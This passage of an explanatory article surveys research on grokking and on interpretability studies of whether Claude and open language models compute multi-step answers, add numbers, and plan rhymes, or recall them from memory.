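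As models grow, memorization time falls faster than generalization time, so at some size memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. Across the ten primes, this crossover size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking set in. But consistent grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than the crossover, perhaps partly because the measured generalization time includes any memorizing done along the way.

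More data also slows memorization. Song and Ye extrapolated from their measurements to predict that no model of any size would grok in every run above a prime of about 168. They found five exceptions at the primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

### Combining facts

Researchers had found delayed generalization outside arithmetic before 2025. Besides the MNIST result, Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that image classifiers became robust to deliberately misleading images long after fitting their training data. In the experiment closest to everyday reasoning, Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and tested whether it could combine two of them without writing out any steps (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024). A real-world equivalent is combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle was born in 1964" to conclude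 that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Anthropic later looked for this kind of two-hop reasoning in Claude.

The transformer was trained on all the single facts and many of the two-hop conclusions that follow from 95% of them. Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on unseen conclusions from the same 95% of facts was at most 9.2%. Accuracy on these unseen conclusions was nearly perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. The other 5% of the facts appeared in training only on their own, and the transformer showed no sign of generalizing to conclusions from them after two million steps.

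The internal circuit explains both results. The lower layers look up the first fact and find the person or thing that links the two, and the upper layers use that link to look up the second fact. The link was already present before grokking but had very little influence on the answer. During grokking, the second lookup grew stronger. It needs its own copy of the facts in the upper layers, but nothing in training leads the network to store a copy there of a fact that is never used as the second fact. The network can therefore combine two facts only if the second is stored in the upper layers.

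The transformer also grokked when the task was to say which of two entities had the higher value on some attribute, but this time it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. Its circuit looks up both values in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

Wang and colleagues also found that the amount of data made little difference to the delay if the ratio of two-hop conclusions to single facts stayed the same. Raising the ratio shortened the delay, and at 18 conclusions per fact the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. They conclude that the deciding factor is a critical data distribution, not a critical dataset size.

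I think this extends the efficiency account more than it contradicts it. In modular addition, extra examples make memorizing less efficient without changing the efficiency of the rule. In the two-hop task, adding entities also adds facts that both solutions have to store. With 2,000 entities and 7.2 conclusions per fact, a memorizing network has to store about 314,000 items and a generalizing one at most 80,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both figures, so their ratio stays the same.

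### Language-model pretraining

Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have little chance to keep training on a fixed set of examples after fitting it. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization under these conditions in ten versions of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they gave each version a little extra training to follow instructions and then scored it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and college chemistry.

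Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of related text, and mathematics and code required more memorization than the other two subjects. The researchers say that grokking across all the data at once "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". They report a local version instead, in which the model first memorizes particular groups of passages and its performance on related questions jumps later.

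This differs from grokking in the original sense because, as Li and colleagues point out, the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, which earlier work might have called generalization. The method also partly explains the jumps. The researchers kept mainly the questions the model ended up answering correctly and grouped them by when the answers became consistently right, so each group was bound to show a rise at about that time.

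The study also looked inside OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a selection of specialized subnetworks. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the routes that different passages took through the model kept becoming more alike. Across the four subjects, the similarity of the routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at about 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. But these figures rest on at most ten versions of the model, and any two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate. The results suggest that the model keeps reorganizing what it has learned after the loss levels off, but they don't show that the reorganization causes the better scores.

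## Does Claude compute its answers or recall them?

Claude does both, sometimes on the same question. The best-known evidence is a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the cases, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes them in technical detail. The researchers studied a finished model, so they could examine the kind of computation behind a given answer but, unlike the grokking researchers, could not watch a circuit form during training.

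### Attribution graphs

Many neurons in a large language model take part in several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for interpretable concepts. One feature might stand for Texas, and another for the expectation that a capital city comes next. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which only a tiny fraction are active at any one token. The analysis of a prompt runs as follows:

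1. The researchers run Claude on the prompt and build a replacement model for it, with features in place of the neurons. They copy Claude's attention patterns and hold them fixed, and they add error terms that make up any remaining difference from Claude's own activity.
2. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
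3. They discard the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the behaviour explained. Then they group related features by hand.
4. They suppress or add groups of features in Claude itself and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives Claude's answer, even if it reaches that answer differently. Without those terms, the best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the model on only 50% of test prompts, excluding the tokens that the model predicted most confidently. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

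Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are selected successes, which they call existence proofs. These cases can show that Claude sometimes computes an answer in steps, but not how often.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

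In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself, the Texas features weakened, the capital features stayed about the same, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

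But the graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut. Anthropic's summary omits the shortcut and describes Claude as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The California swap shows that Claude can use the middle step, but not how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the shortcut, because a strong enough intervention could override the shortcut.

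### Tests on more two-hop questions

Anthropic researchers repeated the swap on newer models with a different tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction of internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that word immediately or later. They could then identify words that were active inside the model but absent from the text. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6.

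The researchers ran the test on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But the pattern for "spider" might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model uses the middle step to work out the answer.

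Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing these patterns altogether reduced Claude's multi-step reasoning to near zero, while the model still wrote fluently and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. If memorized shortcuts had been enough for most of the multi-step questions, more of that performance should have survived. However, the removal was not very selective, since it also badly damaged summarizing and rhyming. Anthropic did this work on its own models. In a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 study of modular addition, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

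Other researchers have tried to prevent models from using the shortcut, and their results are less favourable to two-step reasoning. The most recent test is in *Physics of Language Models* (2026). Each prompt gives the birth years of three people, says which of them was born in the same year as each of three others, and asks for the birth year of one of the others. Because the prompt supplies the facts, a memorized answer is of little use. Guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. No other kind of model they trained did reliably better than guessing.

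This result doesn't transfer directly to Claude. The models were small and had seen much less text than a commercial model does, and they had to combine facts in the prompt, whereas the Dallas question draws on facts stored in the weights. The result does show that a model can learn to produce fluent language without learning two-step reasoning.

For stored facts, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a study in which performance fell to a little over a third of its original level once direct shortcuts were removed. The survey concludes that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory, though shortcuts cannot easily explain the performance that remained.

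A model can also complete the first step and fail at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models found the linking person or place but often didn't use it in their higher layers. One possible reason, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, is that the second step comes too late, in layers that lack what it requires. The small transformer that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained on invented facts had the same problem.

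### Adding 36 and 59

Claude partly relies on recall to add two-digit numbers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path works on the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates another feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as looking up a memorized table of one-digit sums. A second path estimates the total as roughly 92. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

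The interventions mostly fit this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the estimate. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, Claude answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

This is quite different from the rotation method of the modular-addition network, although Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found the Clock algorithm among the mechanisms language models use for addition. Here too, stored items help with new cases, because a table of 100 one-digit sums is enough to get the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

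Claude also uses the table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when Claude predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Claude probably had not memorized this citation, since a memorized year would not have changed with the digits being added.

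Claude's own account of its method doesn't help answer this question. When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is the procedure taught in school, but it does not appear in the graph.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write that line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

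Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude end the line with "habit". Adding a "green" feature from another poem made it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same intervention at any other token had no effect on the last word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped promote "like", which sets up the comparison, and without them Claude built the line differently.

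The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or their 30 million features may not include ones for the words it planned. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line they list as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the true rate may be slightly lower. The figure of about half is a better guide to how often Claude plans a word on its own, because the 70% measures how reliably it uses a word the researchers injected.

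*Verbalizable Representations* adds an example that doesn't depend on the 2025 method. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude planned to end on "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

Planning of this kind can involve recall. Claude could have memorized that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", but recall does not easily explain how it fits a new line to the chosen word.

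### Do other models plan?

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. Three studies in 2026 looked for the same planning behaviour in open models, and their results seem to conflict. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found planning in all 23 models it tested, starting at one billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found little planning in couplets written by the Qwen-3 models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on a rhyme stored at the line break.

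Forward planning is when a model's internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word, and backward planning is when the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. Claude did both in the carrot couplet. The "rabbit" features made it end on "rabbit", and they also promoted "like" several words earlier.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Forward planning in couplets | Backward planning in couplets |
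|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words, at the line break | Yes; planned words found in about half the poems | Yes, in examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Average activity for a rhyme sound, at the last word or the line break | All models at the last word; pronounced at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Above chance in all models |
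| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Features for a rhyme sound, at the end of the first line | Yes, in the larger models | Little |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, 0.6B–70B | Activity copied from a couplet with another rhyme, at the last word or the line break | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |

Much of the disagreement is about position in the text. Maar and colleagues steered each model by adding the average difference in activity between, for example, lines that rhyme with "sick" and lines that rhyme with "pain". Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. But that word sets the rhyme, so changing the activity there is close to changing the first line. A model that doesn't plan, and uses that word only when it generates the rhyme, would respond the same way.

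Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models begin the second line of a rhyming couplet with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that represent its approaching end direct attention back to the first line, and the models copy the rhyme sound from there.

The line break is a better test because nothing in the token specifies a rhyme. Ma and Rui copied activity at the line break from one couplet into another, using five pairs of prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme (confidence interval 48% to 78%). Around layer 30, the position that controlled the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. The effect was near zero in all the other models they tested. These results agree with those of Maar and colleagues, who had found the same split between positions. Their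 second exception, Gemma2 9B, was not among the models Ma and Rui tested.

Ma and Rui also show that finding a rhyme inside a model isn't enough to show that the model uses it. They trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break, and these worked well on the largest Qwen and Llama models too. But changing the rhyme information there made almost no difference to what those models wrote.

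Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning differently from Hanna and Ameisen. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If it chose the original rhyme sound more often than chance, the rest of the line must have been leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards a new rhyme, let it write a second line, and removed the last word. Still steering towards the new rhyme, they found that the model was about as likely to produce it after this line as after the original one, so the new wording did not lead up to it any better.

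The second test is harder to pass because the steering promotes the new rhyme whichever line the model is given, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. The first test isolates the wording, but a short phrase just before the rhyme may be enough to pass it. For example, "in the" makes "night" likely without any preparation earlier in the line. Maar and colleagues traced rhyme planning in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads that mattered mostly towards the end of the line, which suggests that much of the backward planning they measured was short-range.

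Both studies also tested a simpler case, choosing between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model needs the noun available before it picks the article. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". In the models that succeeded, suppressing features for words such as "accountant" made "an" less likely. Maar and colleagues, by contrast, could shift the choice of article in all 23 models by steering towards a different noun.

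The strength of the intervention probably explains part of this difference. Steering can amplify a representation that is too weak to affect the output by itself. When Hanna and Ameisen made the planning features five times as strong in examples that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had got wrong, the models became much more likely to choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen regard this as a planning mechanism that has begun to form but isn't yet reliable. On this task, whether a small model "plans" depends on whether the term includes what it can do only when steered.

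None of the main couplet experiments on open models tests quite what Lindsey and colleagues reported, because they steer towards a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. The closest parallel comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", in a small minority of Qwen-3 14B's couplets. These features were active shortly before the word appeared. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary prose, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night", but it rarely planned further ahead than that.
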